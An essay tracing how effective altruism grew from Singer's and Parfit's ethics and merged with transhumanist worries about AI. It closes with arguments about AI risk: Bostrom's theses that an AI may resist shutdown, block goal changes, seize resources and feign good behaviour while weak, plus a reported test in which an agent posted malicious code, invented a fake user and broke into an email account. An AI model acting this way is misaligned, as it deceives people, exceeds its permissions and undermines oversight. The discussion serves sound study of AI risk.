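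The second premise is Singer's strong principle. He also offered a weaker one, which requires us to prevent very bad things only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Suppose a family spends £2,000 a year on a foreign holiday and £1,000 on a daughter's music lessons. Under the weak principle, the family must give up the holiday but may keep the lessons, because her education matters morally. Under the strong principle, it must also give up the lessons if the money would save a life, and keep giving until another pound would hurt the family as much as it would help someone else. Singer accepted that this would leave donors nearly as poor as the refugees. He thought the strong principle was correct, but added that even the weak one would transform how rich people live.

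Most critics agree that we should save the child in the pond but object that the general principle is too demanding. Samuel Scheffler argued in 1982 that each of us may give our own projects more weight than they have from an impartial point of view. Liam Murphy argued in 2000 that we owe only what would be enough if everybody did their part, so we need not make up for people who give nothing.

Singer answered the fair-share objection in *The Life You Can Save* (2009) with an example. Ten children are drowning and ten adults are nearby, but five of the adults walk away. Once the other five have each rescued a child, they have done their share, but five children are still in the water, and few of us think the rescuers may stop there. The example answers Murphy well but Scheffler less well, because Scheffler can agree that we must sometimes do more than our share and still hold that there is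 a limit. In practice, Singer separated what is right from what it is useful to ask of people in public. He suggested that comfortable people give about 5% of their income, and rich people more.

Singer's argument is not specific to famine. When some people objected that relief was pointless while populations kept growing, he replied that in that case we ought to be working for population control. Effective altruists later changed causes in the same way, keeping the duty to help but sending the money wherever they thought it would do the most good.

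Extinction is a harder case than famine, because most of the people it would deprive of a life would never exist. Parfit's biographer David Edmonds said in an interview (Yeoh 2023, *David Edmonds*) that for Parfit time was as irrelevant as geography, so a life in a hundred years matters as much as one today. That extends Singer's point about distance to future people who will exist anyway. Extending it to people who will exist only if humanity survives requires the total view or something close to it.

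### What a pound can buy

In 2005, as a graduate student at Oxford, Toby Ord chose an exam essay topic that asked whether we should forgo a luxury whenever that would save someone's life. In *Opening Keynote at the EAG San Francisco 2016*, which he gave with MacAskill, Ord recalled that the answer had seemed obviously yes, until he saw that it might mean never having a luxury again. After a few weeks reading Singer and the philosopher Peter Unger, he decided to live on a limited income and give most of his money away.

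Singer had asked how much we should give, and Ord also asked how much each pound would achieve. For this he borrowed from health economics. Since the late 1960s, economists had measured the benefits of treatments in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year of illness as less. Britain's National Health Service uses the measure to decide which treatments to pay for.

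Ord's best-known comparison, from 2013, is between guide dogs and surgery to prevent blindness. Training a guide dog and teaching its owner to use it costs about $40,000 in the United States. Surgery that prevents blindness from trachoma, an eye infection common in poor countries, costs less than $20. The price of one guide dog could protect the sight of some 2,000 people. Ord also pointed out that someone who gives ten times as much, to a charity that does ten times as much good with each pound, does a hundred times as much good.

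The reasoning behind this shift is more secure than the figures. In 2011 GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, checked a standard reference work's estimate of the cost of treating intestinal worms. The published figure was $3.41 for each year of healthy life gained. After GiveWell corrected the errors, it was about $326, nearly a hundred times as much. The first charity that Ord's group recommended treated parasitic worms. If an estimate for a cheap pill tested in trials could be this far wrong, effective altruists' estimates of how much a donation reduces the risk of extinction deserve much less trust, because no trial can correct them.

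### The graveyard

William MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, met Ord in the spring of 2009. He had spent the previous summer raising money for the charity CARE International, and was frustrated that so many academics accepted Singer's ideas without acting on them. His supervisor suggested that he talk to Ord. They planned to talk for an hour in the graveyard of MacAskill's college and stayed for five. Ord told him about life years, worms and the effects of different meats on animal welfare. He also mentioned existential risk, and MacAskill recalled in 2016 that "at the time I thought he was literally insane".

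They launched Giving What We Can that November. Its pledge of a tenth of income is a modest answer to the demandingness objection. Ord answers it more personally in *Toby Ord*, a profile on the charity's website, where he says that giving turned out to be "no real sacrifice at all". That may be true of him, but he is unusually committed and has a secure career, so his experience is weak evidence of what others can bear.

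In the keynote Ord counted 23 founding members. Jeff Kaufman, an early effective altruist, counts 30 in *When Did EA Start?* (2023), a small discrepancy which shows that memories of dates and numbers are only approximate. In November 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. They first called it High Impact Careers and then, briefly, 70,000 Hours.

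The founders also wanted an umbrella organisation for the two projects and named it the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ord said in 2016 that they had not expected the name to spread to the whole movement. The phrase predates the organisation, though the founders may not have known this. Kaufman found a 2003 entry for "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity, and a 2007 post in which Yudkowsky wrote of an "effective altruist". Kaufman treats Yudkowsky's use as a coincidence, and nobody has shown that the Oxford group took the name from either source.

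### Parfit and the pledge

For *GWWC Pledge History* (2023), Kaufman, whose wife used to run Giving What We Can, recovered the early wordings of the pledge from the Internet Archive. His dates come from copies of the website made at the time rather than from memory.

| When the wording appeared | What the money was for | What this allowed |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2011 | "to fight poverty in developing countries" | Work against poverty |
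| February to June 2014 | "to help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" | Saving lives without raising incomes, and preventing disasters that would hit poor countries |
| November 2014 to January 2015 | "to improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come" | Any cause, including animals |

In his 2023 biography of Parfit, Edmonds gives him much of the credit for the change. Parfit wanted the word "promise" in place of "pledge", and he disliked "giving" because it suggested that rich people had a right to their incomes. He objected mainly to the restriction to poverty, since he thought donors should be able to support work on the problems of the future. According to Edmonds, others came to agree with him and the charity rewrote the pledge.

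The first change of 2014 fits this account, since it added the words about the years to come and Parfit signed that same year. But Kaufman could find no discussion of the change from that time, so the evidence for Parfit's part in it is what people later told his biographer.

The second change is much better documented, and the documents give other reasons for it. In *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge*, posted for comment in 2014, the staff explained that Singer and MacAskill were about to publish books on effective altruism, and that newcomers would need one clear commitment whatever cause they favoured. The new pledge would mainly open membership to donors to animal charities. The staff expected the change to matter little to people who cared most about the long-term future, since the existing pledge already covered future people and some members already gave to prevent catastrophes.

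A member named Gregory objected that nearly all morally serious people agree about helping the very poor, while far fewer agree about animals or existential risk. He feared that the charity's work on poverty would become a "facade", kept up by insiders who thought other causes mattered more. Gleiberman later claimed that this had been the plan from the start, whereas Gregory believed the mission was real and in danger. The charity's staff replied that members who gave to Bostrom's institute also cared deeply about poverty, and that the charity's own research would stay on poverty.

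Parfit spoke to effective altruists several times in his last years. He lectured on population ethics in July 2014 at Good Done Right, a conference at All Souls, and spoke at Harvard the following April. At the Oxford Union in 2015, he praised the new groups for helping the world's two billion poorest people, and called this "the greatest moral problem" that rich people were likely to face. Parfit had objected to a pledge limited to poverty, but he still gave poverty this rank a year after signing it.

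In 2016 Parfit read some unpublished work to an effective altruist conference in Oxford. He argued that ending human history would make things go very much worse, and then discussed what he called the triviality problem. Suppose each of a million people can give either an extra year of life to one stranger or an extra minute to each of the same million strangers. If they all choose the minute, each stranger gains nearly two years, even though the year seems the better gift. His real-world examples were pollution and global warming. The same reasoning matters to anyone who gives money to prevent extinction, because one donor changes the risk by a tiny amount for a great many people.

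### Ord and Bostrom

MacAskill's story about the graveyard is the earliest sign that one of the founders cared about extinction, though he told it seven years later. Ord has explained his own concern in two ways. In 2016 he recalled finding the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons* "a very interesting and powerful idea" when he read it. In an interview about *The Precipice*, he told Andy Fitch that he was first concerned with poverty, and that in the years he was setting up the charity, conversations with Bostrom led him to existential risk.

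The two accounts are compatible. Parfit could have given Ord a reason to care about the future, and Bostrom could have given him a reason to think it was in danger. But Ord didn't say when he read Parfit's chapter, so it is unclear which influence came first. Because Parfit supervised his doctorate, Ord could have met the argument before he knew Bostrom well. Ord and Bostrom's joint article on human enhancement confirms only that they were working together by 2006.

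If Ord was already worried about extinction by 2009, he probably launched a charity for the poor because donors could look up what deworming cost, whereas nobody could show what a donation would do to the risk of extinction. MacAskill's reaction suggests that an appeal about extinction would also have been received badly. Ord told Fitch that he came "over time" to see future people as just as real as those alive now. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours published an interview, *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, whose full title adds "more than anything else". Its reading list includes Bostrom's website on existential risk and a doctoral thesis by Nick Beckstead.

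### Beckstead's thesis

Beckstead, an American philosopher, submitted *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* at Rutgers University in New Jersey in May 2013. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, reasoned as follows:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
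3. Some of the things we could do would change the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount. An improvement of one part in a million would be enough.
4. If the second and third points are right, then what matters most, for the world as a whole, is how we affect that course.

By "humanity" he meant our own species and any valuable successors. He called his conclusion unconventional and his support for it "highly speculative".

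In his thesis, Beckstead took the kind of case that interested Ord and also counted its indirect effects. He pointed out that when we cure a child of blindness, the child may earn more, besides having a better life, and the parents will have more time. These effects will pass to other people and then to their descendants, and if they continue for long enough, they could outweigh the benefit to the child. He called them ripple effects. The same reasoning led him to rate the suffering of animals in factory farms as much less important, compared with other problems, than he had before, because he thought that reducing it would do little to change the far future.

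Beckstead preferred to talk about changing humanity's trajectory, of which preventing an existential catastrophe is the most extreme example. Teaching the next generation slightly better values might also make the whole future slightly better. But he thought existential risk might be the most attractive target, because the threats are real, markets and governments have little incentive to deal with them, and we can work on them without knowing what the far future will be like.

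Much of Nick Beckstead's argument for the importance of the far future rests on a principle he called Period Independence. It holds that if history is divided into long periods, how much a good period adds to the whole does not depend on what happens in the others. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, he defended it with a story. World leaders decide to build a defence against asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that beings in an unreachable region of space planted life on Earth, and that vast numbers of them had lived wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the defence matters less because the universe has already contained plenty of good. That conclusion is absurd, but it follows from any theory on which each additional good life adds less value than the one before.

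Beckstead's opponents offer a thought experiment in which our descendants settle much of the galaxy and last for a hundred trillion years, until the stars burn out. They then have a chance to found one more colony, which would last a billion years. This seems less important than founding such a colony after only a billion years of civilisation, but Period Independence implies that the two are equally important. Beckstead found this objection intuitive but attributed the intuition to a bias towards judging benefits by proportion. In one experiment, people chose between two programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 250,000 and the other in a camp of 11,000. They preferred to help the smaller camp, where the programme would save 41% of the refugees rather than 2%.

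The bias may well explain part of the intuition, but it can't show that a sceptic about the last colony is wrong. Beckstead also admitted a problem he could not solve. The simplest assumptions behind his argument imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, is better than a certain finite one. Rejecting that conclusion means giving up other principles that seem obvious. He advised readers to keep using inconsistent principles "tastefully".

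Beckstead was already part of the effective altruism movement. By July 2013 he had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell. He was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just joined Bostrom's institute. That year he gave a talk on changing very long-run outcomes at the Centre's weekend away. He later worked at Open Philanthropy and, in 2022, ran the FTX Future Fund. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill name his thesis and Bostrom's 2003 paper as the precedents for their argument.

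### LessWrong and Felicifia

*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes four communities that converged between 2008 and 2012: the Oxford group; GiveWell and its donors; Yudkowsky's institute and the rationalists around LessWrong; and Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Felicifia began as Seth Baum's blog in 2006 and became a forum in 2008. Its users included Ord, MacAskill, Sam Bankman-Fried and Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked on AI risk with Yudkowsky.

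Anthis wrote this history a decade later, but archived threads and posts support much of it. In January 2010 he asked the forum which careers did the most good. Members suggested giving away a large salary, working directly on a problem, and building the movement. 80,000 Hours, which launched almost two years later, advised on much the same choices. In his 2016 talk, Ord described giving away a large salary, or "earning to give", as a radical new idea that the Oxford group was pushing. But Kaufman dates a post on it by Brian Tomasik, another Felicifia member, to 2006. Ord also said that he and MacAskill had discussed careers in 2009, so the two groups may have reached the idea separately.

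The rationalists and Oxford influenced each other. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute when it sponsored the rationalists' blogs, and said he was the one who told them about GiveWell. He called the result "a marriage made in heaven", because many of them wanted to be quantitative about charity. In December 2010 LessWrong held a contest for the best explanation of efficient charity, which the blogger Scott Alexander won. Existential risk was already a common topic on the site, so a reader who came to compare malaria charities could easily find the argument about AI as well. Readers would not yet have found that argument at Giving What We Can.

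The largest donors took up AI risk later than the movement's members did. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky posted an essay on LessWrong explaining why he would not recommend giving to Yudkowsky's institute. In September 2016, by then running Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. The journalist Dylan Matthews, a supporter of effective altruism, had attended its conference at Google's headquarters in August 2015 and complained in *Vox* that a movement against poverty was turning into one for AI research.

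### What members said in surveys

In 2019 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,500 effective altruists. When they had to choose one broad cause, about two fifths picked the long-term future and catastrophic risks, and fewer picked global poverty. About two fifths said they had changed cause since joining the movement. More than half of those who had changed had moved away from poverty, and more than half had moved to the long-term future. But when the survey listed AI, climate change and other causes separately, global poverty was still the most popular.

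These figures show a shift in the direction critics describe, but also that poverty still had a great many supporters a decade after the first pledge. They probably overstate interest in AI, because keen members are more likely to complete a long survey, and the more involved respondents gave AI more weight. The answers about switching causes also depend on respondents' memories.

The surveys suggest that how people came to effective altruism also changed. Respondents who had joined in the early years were much more likely than later ones to have come through LessWrong. By 2020 about half of all respondents said that 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. Anthis wrote in 2022 that a far smaller share of newcomers were "die-hard utilitarians" than in the early years. The charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of a pledge against poverty, announced in March 2025 that it would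 focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well.

### Singer's reservations

Singer at first accepted the turn towards extinction risk. In August 2013, three months after Beckstead submitted his thesis, Singer, Beckstead and Matt Wage, a former student of Singer's, published a short essay called *Preventing Human Extinction*. They wrote that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, rather than the deaths of billions. Parfit, who had not yet signed the pledge, had made the same judgement about the 100% war.

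Singer became more guarded about existential risk as the cause grew. Bostrom had complained that altruists waste money on feel-good projects. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Singer called this harsh language to use about helping the global poor or reducing the suffering of animals. He agreed that existential risk deserved more attention than it got, but thought that poverty was better at drawing new people into effective altruism.

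Singer gave his clearest warning in October 2021, in a *Project Syndicate* column called "The Hinge of History". He wrote that viewing present problems through the lens of extinction can "shrink those problems to almost nothing", while justifying almost anything that improves our chance of settling space. He pointed to the crimes that Lenin and Stalin committed in the name of a glorious future. He argued that we should prefer ways of reducing the risk of extinction that also help people alive now and in the near future. If this century really is decisive, he wrote, helping people to escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to push history in the right direction, and it will have been a good thing to do even if the century isn't decisive.

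Singer's last point is the most open to challenge. Effective altruists choose between causes because they think some do far more good than others, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to help today's poor were also among the best ways to prevent extinction. Singer needs a reason to expect this, and a general hope that educated people make better decisions is a weak reason when the danger comes from a particular technology. His warning about how people behave when they think the whole future is at stake doesn't depend on that coincidence.

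Singer is therefore the father of the movement but not the source of its concern about AI. His premises support giving to whatever prevents the most harm, and he came to accept that this could include preventing extinction, an idea that others introduced to the movement.

### What the dates support

On the separate-root view, the order of events supports a philosophical origin for effective altruism's work on poverty, but much less so for its concern about AI. Singer's paper led to Ord's essay in 2005 and to the pledge in 2009, with no influence from the Extropians. The documented pressure from Parfit dates from 2014. By then Beckstead had finished his thesis, LessWrong had been discussing extinction for five years and *Superintelligence* was in press or on sale. Evidence that Ord read Parfit's chapter early would considerably strengthen the case for a philosophical origin, but it would explain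 only the fear of extinction, because Parfit gave no reason to fear AI.

The transhumanist account is the stronger one on where the worry about AI came from. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both held it before anyone in the Oxford group did, and Ord and the LessWrong readers who joined the movement got it from them. The account explains the movement itself much less well. MacAskill, who built a good part of it, thought concern about existential risk was mad when he first heard of it. He had a reason to say so, since it makes his later change of mind look honest, but the public pledge confirms that the charity asked its members only for work on poverty in its first four years.

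Mainstream science contributed the movement's methods. In his 2016 history, Ord gives much attention to the doctors and scientists who brought the scientific method into medicine in the late 1800s, the later use of cost-effectiveness to set health priorities, and the researchers who tested whether poor families should pay for bed nets or get them free. He also calls concern about existential risk a natural generalisation of his parents' generation's campaign against nuclear weapons. This describes the logic fairly, but Ord wrote it in hindsight, and neither he nor MacAskill traced their own concern to that campaign.

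The order of events best fits the view that separate traditions merged, though the merger extended beyond Oxford and much of it happened online. The best single piece of evidence is the acknowledgements page of Beckstead's thesis. In May 2013, a year before Bostrom's book came out, Beckstead thanked Parfit, Broome and McMahan for their comments, along with Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill, who had read every chapter. He also thanked Shulman and Katja Grace, later of AI Impacts. These people came from moral philosophy, transhumanism and the rationalist blogs, and by then they were reading one another's drafts. They gave an existing worry about AI a larger audience, a way of comparing it with malaria, and eventually most of its funding.

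## Whether the worry about AI needs this ethics

Someone could reject everything Parfit and Beckstead wrote about future people and still be afraid of AI. The case for concern combines a factual claim, that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, with a claim of value about how bad the catastrophe would be. Sidgwick, Parfit and the longtermists worked on the claim of value. Their arguments can't show that a machine would escape control, just as Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars can't show that a nuclear war is likely.

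People confuse the ethical claim with the claim that AI is dangerous partly because Bostrom defended both. A reader who thinks his calculations about future lives among the stars are absurd may also dismiss his argument about AI, though that argument doesn't use them.

### Why a clever machine might want the wrong thing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's case for the claim of fact rests mainly on two theses he had already published. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. One of the two theses, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of this skill could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom imagined one machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another that wants only to make paperclips. Either could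 plan better than any human being. If he is right, we can't rely on a very intelligent machine to work out for itself that making paperclips isn't worthwhile.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The sand counter can't finish if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if it places no value on its own existence. If its programmers decide that it should count shells instead, fewer grains will get counted, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to acquire more sensors and computers, which would make its count more accurate. Bostrom allowed exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to convince others that it will keep a bargain, or to free the storage space taken up by a goal it will hardly ever use.

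In the book, Bostrom put the theses to work roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligent machine might gain such a lead that nobody could stop it.
2. Its final goal could be almost anything, so we can't assume that it would care about people.
3. Whatever its goal, it would probably have reasons to protect itself and to acquire resources.
4. People depend on some of those resources and might try to switch it off.

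Bostrom concluded that the default outcome could well be disaster, unless the designers find a way to control the machine or give it suitable goals before it becomes too powerful. He added that a machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while it was still weak, so good behavior in testing would prove little. This argument does not rely on utilitarianism or concern for future generations. Bostrom does estimate in the book that the universe could support 10⁵⁸ lives, but he put the estimate in a box, and the argument about machines does not depend on it.

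The premise about goals is the weakest, because the goals a machine could have are little guide to the goals the machines we build will have. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary on the book, stresses how much depends on the words "could be". Bostrom acknowledged that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. He did think it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human values. He made that guess about engineering before companies trained models on most of what people have written. Such models pick up many human norms, though not reliably.

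In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower, more practical version of the thesis. He argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, that if we can build human-level machines we can build them with a very broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence we might build directly or indirectly. Even this version leaves open which goals are likely, and most of the disagreement about AI risk depends on that question.

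Bostrom credited earlier work for the ideas, including two pioneering 2008 papers by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which argued that advanced AI systems would tend to have "basic drives" unless somebody counteracted them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people can have a reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it. To warn against imagining machines as people, he quoted Yudkowsky, who had mocked pulp magazine covers of aliens carrying off women for assuming that aliens would share men's tastes. In 1960, Wiener had already described a war-game machine that skilfully pursued the wrong purpose, winning on points but losing the country.

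The closest philosophical ancestor is David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. That would support the orthogonality thesis, because a machine could then learn every moral truth and remain unmoved. Bostrom avoided relying on Hume, though. He thought it was enough that a machine might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommended, or that it might never acquire those beliefs.

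The paper also considers an objection to its factual claim that draws on Parfit's ethics. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational in itself. If some goals are irrational in themselves, perhaps a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that counting sand is one of them, which would be a reason to worry less about AI. Bostrom replied that he meant only skill at planning when he spoke of intelligence, and the man could still be a superb planner.

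### Eight thousand lives or ten billion

About eight billion people are alive, so an act that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability. If we also count 10¹⁶ future lives, Bostrom's figure for a humanity that never leaves the Earth, the same act saves ten billion in expectation.

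Suppose the act costs a billion dollars. It then saves lives at $125,000 each if we count only people now alive, and at ten cents each if we also count future people. GiveWell estimates that the best malaria charities save a life for about $5,000, so a donor who counts only the living should buy bed nets, while one who accepts the total view should work on extinction. Effective altruists faced this choice, and with these numbers the answer depends on which ethical view they accept.

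A comparison of lives saved per dollar can also justify the worry about AI without this ethics. A billion dollars spent on bed nets would save about 200,000 people. To save more people now alive, the same money would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 25 in a million. That isn't an absurdly large reduction if the risk is large and few people are working on it.

A donor choosing between charities is in an unusual position. A government that learns of a 1% risk of extinction faces 80 million expected deaths, about as many as in the Second World War, even if it counts only people alive today. Narveson, who thought we had no duty to make happy people, could have endorsed spending a great deal to prevent those deaths. The total view makes the loss more than a million times greater, but a legislator doesn't need that larger figure to see a reason to act.

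The ethics matters again when AI could also greatly benefit people now alive, for example by curing ageing, as in Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing. A person-affecting view may then favour taking a gamble now that the total view would put off.

### The price without future people

Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, noticed that effective altruists often assumed that work to prevent extinction makes sense only on the total view, and that nobody seemed to have checked. He made a rough estimate of its value on a person-affecting view in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018).

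The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they had all died at once, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in all. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed, following two biosecurity researchers, that spending a billion dollars a year would cut the century's risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%. On those figures, a year's spending lowers that year's risk by one in a million and saves about 247,000 years of life, at roughly $4,000 each. Lewis's own model used ranges instead of these single numbers, and he got a mean of $9,200 per year of life, within a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

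He concluded that, on a person-affecting view, the best global health charities probably do more good per dollar than work to prevent extinction, but that this work compares well with marginal healthcare spending in rich countries. He also thought this gives people who are unsure about population ethics more reason to support the work, since it would be good on a person-affecting view as well as overwhelmingly important on another.

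The estimate is crude, and Lewis listed its limits. One is that "person-affecting" covers several views. If only people alive today count, then money spent ten years from now does less good, because some of them will have died by then. Other versions also count people who will exist whatever we do, so planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is still wrong. Lewis was most unsure how far a billion dollars would lower the risk. He observed that someone who thinks the figure is much worse disagrees with him mainly about facts, and only slightly about population ethics.

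The model covers risk from all causes, but it is easy to adapt to AI. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten, which is ten times Lewis's figure for all causes. If a billion dollars still removed a hundredth of the risk, the mean cost per year of life would fall to about $920. Bed nets would still cost less, at under $100. But a change from 1% to 10% is the sort people make after reading an argument about machines, without changing their ethics.

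### How a high risk can lower the stakes

David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at the Global Priorities Institute, argues in *High risk, low reward* that the more danger humanity faces, the less valuable it often is to reduce that danger. People who accept the total view usually assume the opposite, but Thorstad grants that view in his calculations.

In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the value of this century and any that follow is on average v/r, or five centuries' worth at a risk of 20%. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, our chance of survival rises by f × r. Multiplying this by the value of survival, v/r, gives f × v, because r cancels.

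So halving a risk of 20% and halving a risk of 2% are both worth half a century of human life. A higher risk gives us more to remove, but it also shortens the future we would be saving. Removing a single percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher, a twentieth of a century at 20% compared with half a century at 2%.

An obvious reply is that later centuries may be better than ours, with more people leading longer and happier lives. Thorstad considers this possibility too. The table shows what we gain by cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value.

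| How the value of a century changes | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in step with time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | about 5 million |

The astronomical numbers are all on the right, where the risk is small, but people who work on existential risk tend to give estimates on the left, where it is large. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six, and the median answer at the conference that Bostrom's institute held in 2008 was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. Even if we could reduce the risk in every future century at once, it wouldn't help much. At a risk of 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth forty-five centuries.

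Thorstad thinks pessimists have one good response, which is that the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20% in both this century and the next, then drops to one in a thousand per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about sixteen centuries like ours, or about 16,000 if the later risk is one in a million. But the drop has to come soon, because if the perils last for twenty centuries before the risk falls to one in a thousand, the same cut is worth about two fifths of a century. Thorstad isn't convinced by the evidence for an early, steep drop.

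Supporters of AI safety reply that a superintelligent machine with good goals might help to prevent wars, engineered plagues and dangerous rival machines, so getting safely through the arrival of AI would itself end the time of perils. This reply is at least consistent, since it would be odd to think a machine could be powerful enough to destroy humanity but too weak to protect it. It also makes the longtermist case for putting AI first depend on two forecasts, that AI could destroy humanity and that it could protect humanity from other threats.

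Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden raise a different challenge for the total view, summarised in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*. Preventing extinction isn't the only way to change how many people will ever live. Bed nets, new norms about family size and a larger supply of natural resources can also change that number. If population grows at a steady rate, saving 1% of today's children makes every later generation about 1% larger. On the total view, that is worth about as much as reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If scarce resources limit population, saving children makes no lasting difference to its size, but finding more resources does. In both cases, someone who counts future people still has to compare preventing extinction with other causes.

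Thorstad's argument is a serious problem for the claim that existential risk dwarfs everything else, but much less of one for the claim that we should do something about AI. In a short version for the Uehiro Centre's blog, he describes the value of a single century of human life as "nothing to sneeze at", and a tenth of that is still enormous. The 80 million expected deaths are all in the present century, so they don't depend on how many centuries follow.

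### What moved the researchers

If people can come to worry about AI without this ethics, some should have done so. The most useful evidence comes from AI researchers who warned about the risk from within their own field, three of whom have explained their reasons at length.

In 1995, when Bostrom was still a student, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the first edition of their AI textbook, whose last chapter has a section on what happens if the field succeeds. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell starts from Wiener's remark about the purpose put into the machine and compares the problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Parfit comes up much later in the book, where Russell asks what a machine that served everyone should do when its choices affect how many people exist. Russell's 1995 question was independent of Oxford, but his later warnings weren't, because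 he had spoken at the 2013 meeting there and endorsed *Superintelligence* on its jacket.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, said he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. "Being intelligent and wanting what we want", he said, are "two very different things", which is the orthogonality thesis in plain English.

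Hinton had heard this before. In 2015 *The New Yorker* described a conversation he had with Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Hinton was already gloomy, mostly because he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, and he remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He said almost the same in Toronto eleven years later. But in 2015 he thought machines more intelligent than people were decades away, and he carried on with his research. When he left Google in 2023, he explained that he had expected them in thirty to fifty years or more and no longer did. Bostrom's argument seems to have had little effect on him until the progress of the models convinced him that such machines would arrive sooner. His account in Toronto of a career spent in optimism doesn't quite fit his gloom in 2015, which is a reason to be cautious about everybody's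 recollections.

Paul Christiano is the hardest of the three to separate from the philosophers. As a young man he wrote a blog, *Rational Altruist*, where he discussed the value of the far future. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records a conversation in which he was already judging the speed of AI research by its effect on existential risk, though he was very unsure whether speeding it up would raise or lower that risk. Faster progress might leave society less prepared, but AI might also help with other existential risks. Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) credits him, along with Leike, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback after a period at Bostrom's institute.

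So Christiano learned to think about the subject inside the lineage, but for years that didn't make him especially alarmed. Bergal interviewed him as one of the optimists in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (2019), when he was working on safety at OpenAI and was a research associate at the institute. He told her there wasn't yet good evidence for a confidently pessimistic view.

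By November 2026, when he was the main speaker at the Hinton Lectures, he had changed his mind. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance at something like a coin flip if development goes on as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the coming year alone was nearer to 10% than to 1%. In the same interview, recorded in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

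He gave two kinds of reason: the pace of progress in the previous three to six months, which he called extremely alarming, and the way the models behave. He described a test earlier in the year by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into a maintainer's email. The agent wasn't trying to take over anything, but it deceived people and seized access to complete an ordinary assigned task. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted that such systems might do this, and the test is better evidence for their thesis than any thought experiment.

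Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and that a takeover would mean "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". Neither point depends on the interests of future people. The objection about sovereignty applies even if machines take power and leave everyone alive and comfortable. Bostrom would call that an existential catastrophe because of the lost potential, but a democrat could object simply because nobody had agreed to it.

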